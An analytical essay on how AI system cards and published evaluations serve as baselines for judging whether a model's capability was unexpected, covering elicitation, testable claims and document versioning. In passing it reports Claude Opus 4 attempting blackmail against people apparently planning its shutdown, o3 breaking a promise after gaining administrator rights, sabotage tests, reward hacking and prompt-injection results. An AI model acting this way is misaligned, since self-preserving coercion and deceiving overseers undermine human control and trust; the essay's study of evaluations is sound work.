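# Judging whether an AI capability was unexpected: system cards, model reports and published evaluations as the baseline

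## What developers publish about a model's abilities before release

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model, describing what the model can do, how staff and outside experts tested it, and what risks they found. When someone later discovers that the model can do something dangerous, the card is the obvious place to check whether the developer expected it.

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, published on 16 April 2025, is a typical example (OpenAI, 2025). An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, had reviewed the test results and determined that the models "do not reach the High threshold in any of our three Tracked Categories". If a researcher found a year later that o3 could do something alarming, the finding would contradict that statement only if it showed that o3 reached the High threshold in at least one of those categories.

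Settling this also requires OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines "High". The framework covers three fields in which a model might contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For each field, OpenAI sets capability thresholds at which it requires stronger safeguards. A model at High significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while one at Critical, the level above, risks opening a new route.

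| Field | A model is at High if it | What OpenAI reported for o3 and o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Both can help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat |
| Cybersecurity | removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking exercises, given 12 attempts at each; neither model got through a simulated network without ready-made solution code |
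| AI self-improvement | has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Competent on well-specified coding tasks, poor on open-ended ones; o3 scored 18% on replicating research papers |

Under these definitions, the statement is hard to disprove. Evidence that o3 can coach a trained virologist would not disprove it, because OpenAI had already reported that the model can help experts. A high score on virology questions would not disprove it either, because every model OpenAI tested on one such set, including the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%.

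A hacking result would be harder to judge. OpenAI built a simulated network modelled on a small online retailer, and no model completed it unaided or with hints. If o3 succeeded with better tools, OpenAI's test result would look too low. But OpenAI's statement about High could still hold, because the designers left one of the network's servers without authentication, and such a target would hardly count as "reasonably hardened".

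OpenAI's assessment of o3 in biology would be wrong if people with basic training could use the model to create a known threat that they could not have created with the tools of 2021. Nobody can responsibly test this to the end, so a challenger has to argue from proxies, as OpenAI did, and the dispute will be about how good those proxies are.

OpenAI also wrote in the April card that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats and that it expected them to cross the High threshold in the near future. Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although the company said it lacked "definitive evidence". Readers of the April card could have expected this classification.

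### Where system cards come from

The system card descends from the model card, a short document that explains what a machine-learning model is for and how to use it responsibly. Researchers proposed the model card in a 2018 preprint, which was published at a conference in 2019. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) credit Meta with the move from model cards to system cards. Meta argued that documenting the model alone is not enough, because risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product. It has since published 22 system cards, mostly explaining to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they show.

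Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, use the same name for something quite different, a long safety report. The card that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued in May 2025 is more than 120 pages long, and its card of September 2026 is more than 200. Google publishes model cards, and Microsoft publishes similar documents called "Transparency Notes". Sidhpurwala and colleagues complain that this lack of a standard confuses anyone who wants to compare products. They work at the software company Red Hat and are promoting their own format, but the complaint is fair. OpenAI measures its models against levels called High and Critical. Anthropic used a scale of "AI Safety Levels" in its card of May 2025, but by September 2026 it judged chemical and biological risk against thresholds called CB-1 and CB-2. Readers have to work out for themselves how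 these levels compare. Californian and EU rules now make parts of this reporting mandatory.

### One card from front to back

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 first describes how the company trained the models and decided to release them. Anthropic tested several snapshots, which are versions saved at different points in training. Some were "helpful-only" versions, which lacked the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Different snapshots did best in different fields. Anthropic gave its executives and board every snapshot's scores in an internal capabilities report, but the public card gives results for the final model unless it notes otherwise. The company may therefore have known of higher scores than those it published.

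The next two parts cover safeguards, which are measures to stop people, or the model itself, from misusing an ability. Examples are refusal training, filters and monitoring. Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of plainly forbidden requests, and to 98.76% with an extra layer of protection. Anthropic also tested whether hidden text on a web page could hijack the model while it was using a computer. The attacks failed in 71% of cases without the added safeguards and in 89% with them.

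The next section is an alignment assessment, which covers how the model behaves when it can choose its own actions. In extreme test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people who appeared to be planning its shutdown. Anthropic described such acts as rare and difficult to elicit in the final model, though more common than in earlier models. Later sections cover the model's possible welfare and then reward hacking, where a model passes a test by a trick instead of doing the task.

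The last part covers dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with or carry out serious harm. Anthropic sorts them into rule-out and rule-in tests. Any model with the dangerous ability should do well on a rule-out test, so a poor score shows that the model falls below the threshold. A rule-in test is harder, and a good score shows that the model has crossed the threshold. Most tests in the card are rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually need trials with human participants.

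One such trial gave some of the most important evidence on biological weapons. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, each with a margin of 11 to 13 points. Opus 4's uplift, the ratio of its group's score to the internet-only group's, was 2.53. Anthropic had decided that a ratio up to 2.8 kept risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the level of concern. Opus 4 also scored 83% and 72% on two separate virology tasks, where a score under 50% counted as reassuring and one over 80% as a sign that the model had crossed the threshold.

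ASL-3 means significant help in making or obtaining and using a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, for people with something like an undergraduate science degree. ASL-4 means substantial help to state programmes. Anthropic ruled out ASL-4 for both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. For Opus 4, it neither ruled out ASL-3 nor found that the model had reached it, but applied the stronger safeguards anyway. A later finding that Sonnet 4 gives ASL-3-level help to people with that background would therefore contradict the system card, while the same finding about Opus 4 would not.

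### Elicitation

Test scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on one set of creative-biology questions, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic considered the lower figure a more realistic measure of the threat, because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right.

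Weak elicitation can also make a newer model look worse than its predecessor. On a suite of AI research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic suspected part of the gap came from prompts its staff had tuned mainly for the older model. This did not affect the decision, because both scores were well below 0.6, Anthropic's threshold for ruling out the ability.

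OpenAI asks its testers to approximate what a determined attacker could extract, using the highest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It still regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on ability, a point it repeats in the o3 card. But the statement that o3 stays below a threshold is a claim about its upper limit, so somebody has to judge how much more ability better elicitation would uncover. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes this "holistic judgment". Outsiders often later discover abilities beyond what the tests showed, because they have months to try prompts and tools that the developer's staff did not.

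### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a model can do under some conditions, while a propensity is something it tends to do without being pushed. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, separated the two in its work for the OpenAI card. When explicitly instructed to sabotage another AI model, o3 scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the earlier o3-mini. Apollo stressed that this measured only ability, since the instructions supplied the goal. In another Apollo test, o3 promised not to use a certain tool in exchange for administrator rights, then used it. That result bears on propensity because nobody had told o3 to break the promise.

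A single test transcript can refute a claim that a model lacks some ability. If the model blackmailed someone in a test, for example, it can blackmail. A clean alignment assessment gives such a claim little support, because a model may be able to do things it never tried in testing.

A product's safeguards can block abilities that the underlying model has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model with identical weights (the numbers that training produces). Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser restrictions. Anthropic also stated in the card that the underlying model has the strongest cyber abilities of any it had released. Someone who tricks Fable 5.1 into writing a cyberattack has therefore found a hole in the safeguards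 rather than an unexpected capability, because Anthropic had already reported the ability.

### Four parts of a comparison

Calling a capability unexpected means comparing a finding with an earlier, dated statement of what somebody expected. The comparison also needs a rule for deciding when the finding departs from the statement.

METR, a research nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, came close to running the whole comparison on o3. It had published a trend in time horizons, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. It then measured o3 at about an hour and a half and o4-mini at an hour and a quarter. According to OpenAI's summary, METR found abilities "surpassing their projections from previous capability scaling trends". However, METR had changed its set of test tasks since publishing the trend, so the new figures were not directly comparable with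 the old ones. A result above the trend also settles little without a rule for how far above it must be to count as unexpected.

Anthropic reached the opposite verdict about hacking. Claude Opus 4 was the first Claude model to solve a network-attack challenge without assistance, and Anthropic called the improvement "within expectation" given general progress in coding and long tasks. It gave no figure or date for that expectation, so outsiders cannot check whether the result matched it.

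OpenAI's threshold statement about o3 is a better baseline because it has a date and the framework's definition of High can serve as a rule, though a rather loose one.

### Unexpected, dangerous, harmful

METR judged only whether o3's results were surprising, and did not take them to mean that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. A capability is dangerous if it could enable serious harm, whether or not people expected it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a clear example. When OpenAI released the model in September 2026, it announced that Astra was its first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on them, without a human directing each step. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber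 capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out. Demonstrating these abilities in Astra now would therefore show something dangerous but expected. The same demonstration would have been unexpected before that warning, when OpenAI had rated no model above High in cybersecurity.

Harm depends on what happens to people, and a model can cause it without being dangerous on this scale or doing anything unexpected. OpenAI's system card reported that o3 gave false answers 33% of the time on a test of factual questions about individuals, about twice the rate of its predecessor, o1. A person who loses a job because an employer trusted one of those false answers has suffered real harm, though it falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Astra's hacking ability harms nobody as long as the safeguards hold and its approved users don't misuse it.

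Public arguments about an AI ability tend to confuse whether it was unexpected, whether it was dangerous, and whether it hurt someone. A developer who responds to a complaint with "we disclosed that" may well have answered the charge that the ability was unexpected, but disclosure doesn't show that it was safe or that nobody was hurt.

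## What a capability statement must contain before a finding can contradict it

A statement about a model's ability is testable if a reader can describe, before running any test, a result that would prove it wrong. For that, the developer has to specify the task, the test conditions, the quantity measured, whether the result is a lower or an upper limit, how confident the developer is in it, and how well skilled people do on the same task. Developers rarely give all six, and each omission causes a different problem.

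### The parts of a testable claim

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 includes results on 33 private questions about biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that readers can't tell whether these questions asked for facts or for plans. If somebody later showed that Opus 4 is good at planning, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the questions had already tested that.

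The answer format matters too. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. On a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio, the organisation that built the test, recommends the harder version, but it published that recommendation only after OpenAI's card came out, so OpenAI did nothing wrong. Still, anyone who relied on the card would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

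The conditions of a test can matter even more than the task. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, gives two examples in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Meta tested language models on hacking tasks without tools or step-by-step reasoning, and concluded that the models had a long way to go. When other researchers supplied both, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then allowed for several attempts and got about 0.72.

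How many attempts a tester should allow depends on whether a user could recognise success. A hacker knows at once whether an attempt worked, unlike an attacker relying on answers to Anthropic's creative-biology questions, so the best of many attempts is a fair measure of the hacking threat.

Safeguards can also hide ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) attributes an apparent dip in GPT-5.2 Thinking's score on a biology test of hands-on knowledge to the model refusing or deflecting 30% of the questions. GPT-5.2-Codex, a sibling model for programming, did so on 0.1%, so comparing only their scores would rank the two models wrongly. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that they don't make the model look less capable.

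Academic researchers are no more careful about this than companies. For *Frontier Lag* (2026), Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among the full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that without such details, a claim about a model is really a claim about one testing configuration.

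Developers also have to state how they count successes. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), a model passes a simulated network if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. On CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, OpenAI measures how often a single attempt succeeds. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten would have about an 80% chance of passing a simulated network, but would score 10% on CVE-Bench. Both measures are sensible, but a reader who doesn't know which one applies can't tell whether a later result is higher or lower.

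A capability statement can set a lower or an upper limit on what a model can do. "The model solved eight of 11 networks" sets a lower limit, so a later success on a ninth doesn't contradict it. The same success would contradict "The model cannot solve more than eight," which sets an upper limit.

Confidence matters because every score comes from a sample. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by the AAIMES Network of government AI institutes, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, which is the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions. Another model that answers 87 correctly may therefore be no better.

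Comparing a model with humans helps readers understand what its score means. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemistry and biology tests, and the new model did somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. This result is much more alarming than steady progress over earlier Gemini models.

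### One sentence about GPT-5.2-Codex

The introduction to OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex card, published on 18 December 2025, says the model is "very capable in the cybersecurity domain but does not reach High capability". Discovering a new hacking skill could not contradict the claim that the model is "very capable", because it would only confirm it.

The second half is an upper-limit claim about OpenAI's High threshold. A model can reach High either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm by either route and found that every incident had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It has a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks) for each skill.

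GPT-5.2-Codex did better than any earlier OpenAI model on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles solved by retrieving a hidden string. It also got through eight of 11 simulated networks and did well on CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency. But OpenAI says that excelling at all three benchmarks is "necessary but not sufficient" for High. If a researcher found better prompts and got the model through every exercise, OpenAI could reasonably reply that a High model must also cope with defenders who notice the attack, and none of the three benchmarks includes any. So no result on these benchmarks would show OpenAI's statement to be wrong.

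OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership did not rate GPT-5.2-Codex High because they judged its performance too inconsistent. OpenAI wrote that the CVE-Bench result fell short of its threshold but did not give the pass rate required. Seven weeks later, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because the model had passed the thresholds on all three benchmarks and OpenAI could no longer rule High out. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and that the two were level on capture-the-flag. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench tasks three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts. If the unpublished threshold lay between those scores, about three successes separated "does not reach" from "cannot rule out" on this benchmark. OpenAI had also added to the simulated networks in the meantime, which may have contributed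 to the change in rating.

The network results are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released a month before GPT-5.2-Codex, solved nine of the same 11 networks, including two that the newer model failed in all 16 attempts. Either the newer model had lost some skill, or 16 attempts were too few to reveal it. OpenAI had used the same sentence to describe GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so readers couldn't have learned from it how the two models differed.

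The best published evidence for OpenAI's judgement came from Irregular, an outside AI security company that gave GPT-5.2-Codex up to 1,000 turns per challenge. The model succeeded on about 80% of the tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, 79% of the network attacks and 49% of the tasks in evading detection. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a separate set that requires planning an attack over many stages and recovering when something goes wrong.

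| Part of the claim | What OpenAI published | What a challenger still lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | A definition of High and three benchmarks | The combination of results that would amount to High |
| Conditions | The tools and the number of attempts for each benchmark | The computing budget, and whether the tested version refused any hacking tasks |
| Quantity | Pass rates, with rules for counting a pass | The pass rate that counts as consistent |
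| Limit | An upper limit ("does not reach") | An argument that better elicitation would not change the verdict |
| Confidence | An expectation that models would cross High "in the near future" | The probability that this model had already crossed it |
| Human comparison | Expert scores on several biology tests | Any expert score in cybersecurity |

OpenAI could have written something like the following. The details in italics are illustrative inventions, not OpenAI's figures.

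> GPT-5.2-Codex, as released on 18 December 2025 *but with its refusal training removed*, completes an attack on a simulated company network *with active monitoring and two human defenders* in at most *one attempt in ten*. This limit holds for an attacker who spends *up to three months improving prompts and tools and up to $500 on computing per attempt, without training the model further*. *We see a 10% chance that an outside team working within these terms will exceed the limit in the next six months. Professional security testers with a week for each network succeed in half of their attempts.*

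An outside team could now prove OpenAI wrong, but one success would not be enough. A model with a true success rate of one in ten will succeed three or more times in 20 attempts about a third of the time, so three successes would be weak evidence against OpenAI's claim. Six or more successes would happen only about 1% of the time, so six would contradict it.

The rewritten claim is also narrower than the original. It covers only attacks on whole networks, so OpenAI would need another claim for finding and exploiting flaws. A model could stay within both limits and still be dangerous in a way nobody had thought to specify. I think most developers would find this uncomfortable, but the original sentence gives no better protection against unforeseen dangers.

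### Why a low score does not set an upper limit

A low score shows only that the model failed under that test's conditions, so a developer who claims an upper limit has to argue that better conditions would not have helped.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence of safety we get when red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) fails to bring out a harmful behaviour. If *q*₁ is the chance that one trial brings out the behaviour in a model that poses an elevated risk, and *q*₀ is the chance that it does so in an acceptably safe one, then *n* independent trials with no harmful result multiply the odds that the model poses an elevated risk by [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

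Suppose a skilled team would succeed against 90% of risky models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is risky fall by a factor of nine, so a reader who started with an estimate of 50% should lower it to 10%. Now suppose a tester runs 520 fixed prompts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing a risky model and a 1 in 2,000 chance of drawing the same output from a safe one. If all 520 fail, the reader should lower the estimate only from 50% to about 44%.

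These rates are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for the teams that test frontier models. But the formula shows that an argument about elicitation has to establish that the testers would probably have succeeded if the model had the ability. Large benchmarks are useful when the behaviour is common. If a model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts, a test of 299 prompts will miss it less than 5% of the time. But Kaur finds that a clean result, however many prompts the tester runs, shows almost nothing about whether some elicitation could make the model produce a rare output.

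Anthropic's claim about Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an example of a weak argument about elicitation. Anthropic said it had shown that the model could not do software engineering tasks of two to eight hours. Part of its evidence was a subset of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1.0 is very roughly the level of a human expert. Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 from its predecessor, but that METR had earlier got 0.51 from that same predecessor. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores for the older model was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

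Anthropic wrote that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because the two organisations used different infrastructure. Stein-Perlman suspects that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, but allows that there may be a good reason. Either way, if another tester can get more than double the score from an older model, the lower score is poor evidence of what the newer model can't do.

Small shortfalls in testing also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if a tester gets 90% of the best possible performance on each of nine settings, such as tools, reasoning and prompts, the overall result is only 39% of the best possible. This treats the settings as independent, which they aren't, since good tools can partly make up for a bad prompt. But a team that handles every setting fairly well can still measure performance far below the model's best.

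A benchmark records a failure even when a model gets stuck on something unrelated to the ability under test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) lists CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots), limits on how many requests a program may send, and fragile screen interfaces. Benchmarks with hundreds of tasks also need low budgets per task, and they measure average performance, while safety questions often concern best-case performance.

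Kapoor and colleagues asked an AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and only once because of the agent, which had forgotten where to find its login details. An automatic benchmark could easily have scored the run as a failure. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which about $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

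Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that one success is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. Benchmarks can also overstate ability, because developers can train models on tasks that resemble the test. So an experiment like this can show that a stated upper limit is too low, but it can't establish the actual limit. To establish one, they recommend reporting success per dollar, or over many attempts, so that readers can judge whether more spending would have improved the agent's results.

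Developers rarely argue the point in their safety frameworks either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, gives Google DeepMind half marks for justifying its elicitation. DeepMind wrote that "we seek to equip the model with appropriate scaffolding", meaning the software that lets a model use tools and work in many steps. The graders objected that this signals an intention without showing that DeepMind's effort would match an attacker's. They credited the company with recognising that tests need a margin for extra elicitation. A margin is the right idea, but readers need to know how large it is and why.

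### How much developers report

The most detailed proposal for fixing this is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drafted and revised it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, elicitation, results, baselines, and interpretation. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for meeting all of it.

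Under STREAM, a report should at minimum list the elicitation methods, including how the testers prompted the model and which tools it had. For full credit, it should also give details such as the compute limits and how the testers designed the prompts. Results should include a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. A human baseline should include the number of people, their qualifications and the time they had. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.

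Two criteria bear directly on whether a finding contradicts a capability statement. Developers should state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they fixed this in advance. They should also predict how much better the model might do over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. In one of the sample texts that McCaslin and colleagues provide, a fictional developer expects users to improve performance on most chemical and biological tasks by about 1.3 times within three to four months. Combined with a test score, such a prediction gives something close to an upper limit on the performance the developer expects.

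STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could run a terrible test, describe it fully and get top marks.

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who all helped write STREAM, applied it to three reports from that spring: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers scored most of the tests independently, and all three then settled disagreements, usually by consensus. They sent the results to the companies for objections before finalising them. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so 23 count.

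No report did well against the criteria for any single test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, and eight of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most five of 19. If one takes the best example of each criterion from any report, 16 of the 23 were at least partly met, eight of them fully, so the companies could improve a lot by adopting one another's best reporting practices.

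No report met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues found no sample questions, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete conditions that would have falsified a conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how the results would combine into a higher or lower risk level.

The study is small, and the scorers applied their own standard. They acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements, and they think reporting has become more detailed over time. They also chose some of the most detailed reports available, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse.

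*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checklist for reporting who did the testing, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The testers should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on these points, from 0 for no information to 2 for full information, and the average was 0.86.

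Only seven of the 20 specified the testers' resources, such as computing power and time, so readers of the other 13 cannot judge how hard the testers tried. None gave conditions that would make its results out of date, such as further training. This is a serious gap because people will consult these documents a year later to decide what the developer expected.

Even good reporting of results doesn't explain how a developer reached its conclusion from them. OpenAI concluded that o3 was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but not there yet. Stein-Perlman reviewed the four biology tests behind this conclusion. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI called the test nearly saturated, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman thinks these results suggest that o3 had dangerous abilities and certainly don't rule them out.

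OpenAI may have had a good answer, since its threshold is about what novices can achieve with the model's help, and a model that answers written questions like an expert may still be unable to guide a beginner through laboratory work. But OpenAI did not make this argument in the card or say which results would have changed its conclusion. Stein-Perlman makes the same complaint about Claude Sonnet 4, for which Anthropic listed many test thresholds but mostly did not explain what they meant or which ones decided the outcome.

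Stein-Perlman describes the examples of poor elicitation as cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that under-elicitation happens but not how often. The complaint about missing explanations is better supported, since Reed and colleagues checked the reports criterion by criterion and also found that nobody had stated what would falsify their conclusions.

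### What developers can reasonably withhold

Developers have reasons not to publish everything. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would show attackers how to do the same, as the AAIMES Network points out, and sample answers to questions about weapons could help someone build one. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test useless. Reed and colleagues add that companies may see some elicitation methods as commercially valuable.

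These reasons justify withholding some details from the public, but not from everybody. The AAIMES Network suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer itself. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party that vouches for them in the report. This would still help settle later disputes, because the independent party could check what the developer had expected.

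Time and money are also constraints. Testers often work under severe time pressure, and Staufer and colleagues accept that fuller reporting would take time that could go into testing, especially at small organisations. Some of the missing evidence is expensive to produce. OpenAI recruited 12 experts with doctorates to provide a baseline for one of its biology tests, and doing the same for week-long hacking exercises would cost far more. Open-ended experiments can be expensive too. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost at about $20,000 for Anthropic's project to have Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run.

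But the developer already has most of the information a challenger needs. OpenAI published Irregular's average cost per solved challenge, which ranged from $5.90 for finding and exploiting flaws to $32.80 for network attacks, and could have given similar figures for its own tests. It also had a threshold for CVE-Bench when it released GPT-5.2-Codex, because it wrote that the model had not reached the threshold. Publishing that number would have taken one sentence, and it's hard to see how it would have helped an attacker.

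The better objection to firm numerical thresholds is that they can mislead. OpenAI weighs its evidence as a whole, and a model might pass every benchmark without being able to attack a well-defended network. A company that had published a firm threshold might then have to choose between breaking its word and imposing safeguards it considered unnecessary. The AAIMES Network also warns that rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. Reed and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers would publish indicative results that would suggest a higher risk than expected, and could later revise their interpretation if they did so openly. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.3-Codex. The model passed the company's internal thresholds, and OpenAI applied the stronger safeguards while admitting that it did not know whether the model was at High.

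## Which version of the document counts, and when it must be revised

The cover of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is dated May 2025, but Anthropic has edited the text twice since then. In July 2025 it added a footnote and fixed small errors. On 2 September it corrected the scores on "Impossible Tasks", a test of reward hacking that gives the model programming tasks it can't solve honestly. A changelog at the front lists both edits.

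Anthropic had already published the correct scores on 5 August, in an addendum about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1. Until then, the only public scores were wrong, and for the next four weeks the card and the addendum disagreed. Someone who measured Opus 4's cheating rate in June could have got a result that contradicted the card at the time but matches the current version.

The changelog lets readers work this out only roughly. The July entry records that Anthropic added footnote 28 but doesn't give its subject, and the September entry names the test but doesn't give the old or new scores. Readers therefore need a copy from June to know what Anthropic was reporting then.

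These corrections were harmless, but the same kind of edit could make a discovery look expected. Suppose a researcher tells a developer that its model can write working attacks on one type of industrial controller. The developer adds a sentence about industrial controllers to its card, and the researcher publishes a month later. A journalist who checks the card that day will find the ability listed and may conclude that the developer knew about it before the researcher's report.

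### Which model the card describes

Like documents, models change, often while keeping the same name. OpenAI's system card for o1, published on 5 December 2024, caused a dispute about which version of the model had been tested. On several of OpenAI's own tests, o1 did worse than o1-preview, the early version it replaced. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon explained that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the released o1. Its dangerous-capability evaluations had used an earlier snapshot, or "checkpoint", that was worse at following instructions.

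In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had published a weaker model's results under o1's name, even though the tests were supposed to establish before o1's release whether it was dangerous.

The card partly supports this complaint. According to the copy that OpenAI posted as a preprint later that month, the dangerous-capability evaluations and outside red-teaming used a near-final checkpoint, while OpenAI's own tests of refusals and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) used the version released on 5 December. So thezvi was right about the risk tests but wrong to dismiss the refusal scores on the same grounds. OpenAI said the later changes came from incremental training on the same base model, which improved how well o1 followed instructions and formats, and it judged that the earlier results still applied.

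Better instruction-following matters in a test of what a model can do with tools, as METR's evaluation of o1, which OpenAI summarised in the card, shows. After METR adapted its software to the model, o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR still estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were spurious, for reasons such as the model misusing its tools, and did not consider the result a good upper limit on what o1 could do.

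thezvi found METR's result "rather scary" beside OpenAI's ratings, which were Low for both cybersecurity and autonomy, and presumed that METR had tested the final o1. In fact METR had also worked with an earlier checkpoint. The version therefore can't be the whole reason why METR's result looked more worrying. METR used different tasks and put a lot of work into elicitation, and either could account for much of the gap.

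The card's risk scores and ratings serve as different baselines. The scores describe the near-final checkpoint, so a higher score from the released o1 doesn't contradict them. The ratings also cover the released o1, because OpenAI decided that they carried over. Evidence that the released model deserved a higher autonomy rating would therefore show that OpenAI's rating was wrong, whichever version it had tested.

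Outside testers often get an early version. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, tested a pre-deployment version of o1 and warned that an updated version might give different findings. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model. To have the final version tested before release, developers would have to wait after finishing the model, and they are usually in a hurry. But they could rerun the most important tests on the final version soon after release and add the results to the document.

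OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* was clearer the following month. It lists two checkpoints and identifies the tests that OpenAI ran on the earlier one, which were the red-teaming behind its risk recommendations and two human studies of persuasion. All the other results come from the launched model. OpenAI also warned that performance in production may vary with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message).

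When OpenAI compares a new model with older ones still in service, it uses the latest versions of the older models, so their scores may differ from those published at launch. The o1-mini scores in the o3-mini card therefore come from a later version of o1-mini. A reader who wants to know what OpenAI reported when it launched o1-mini has to find the original document.

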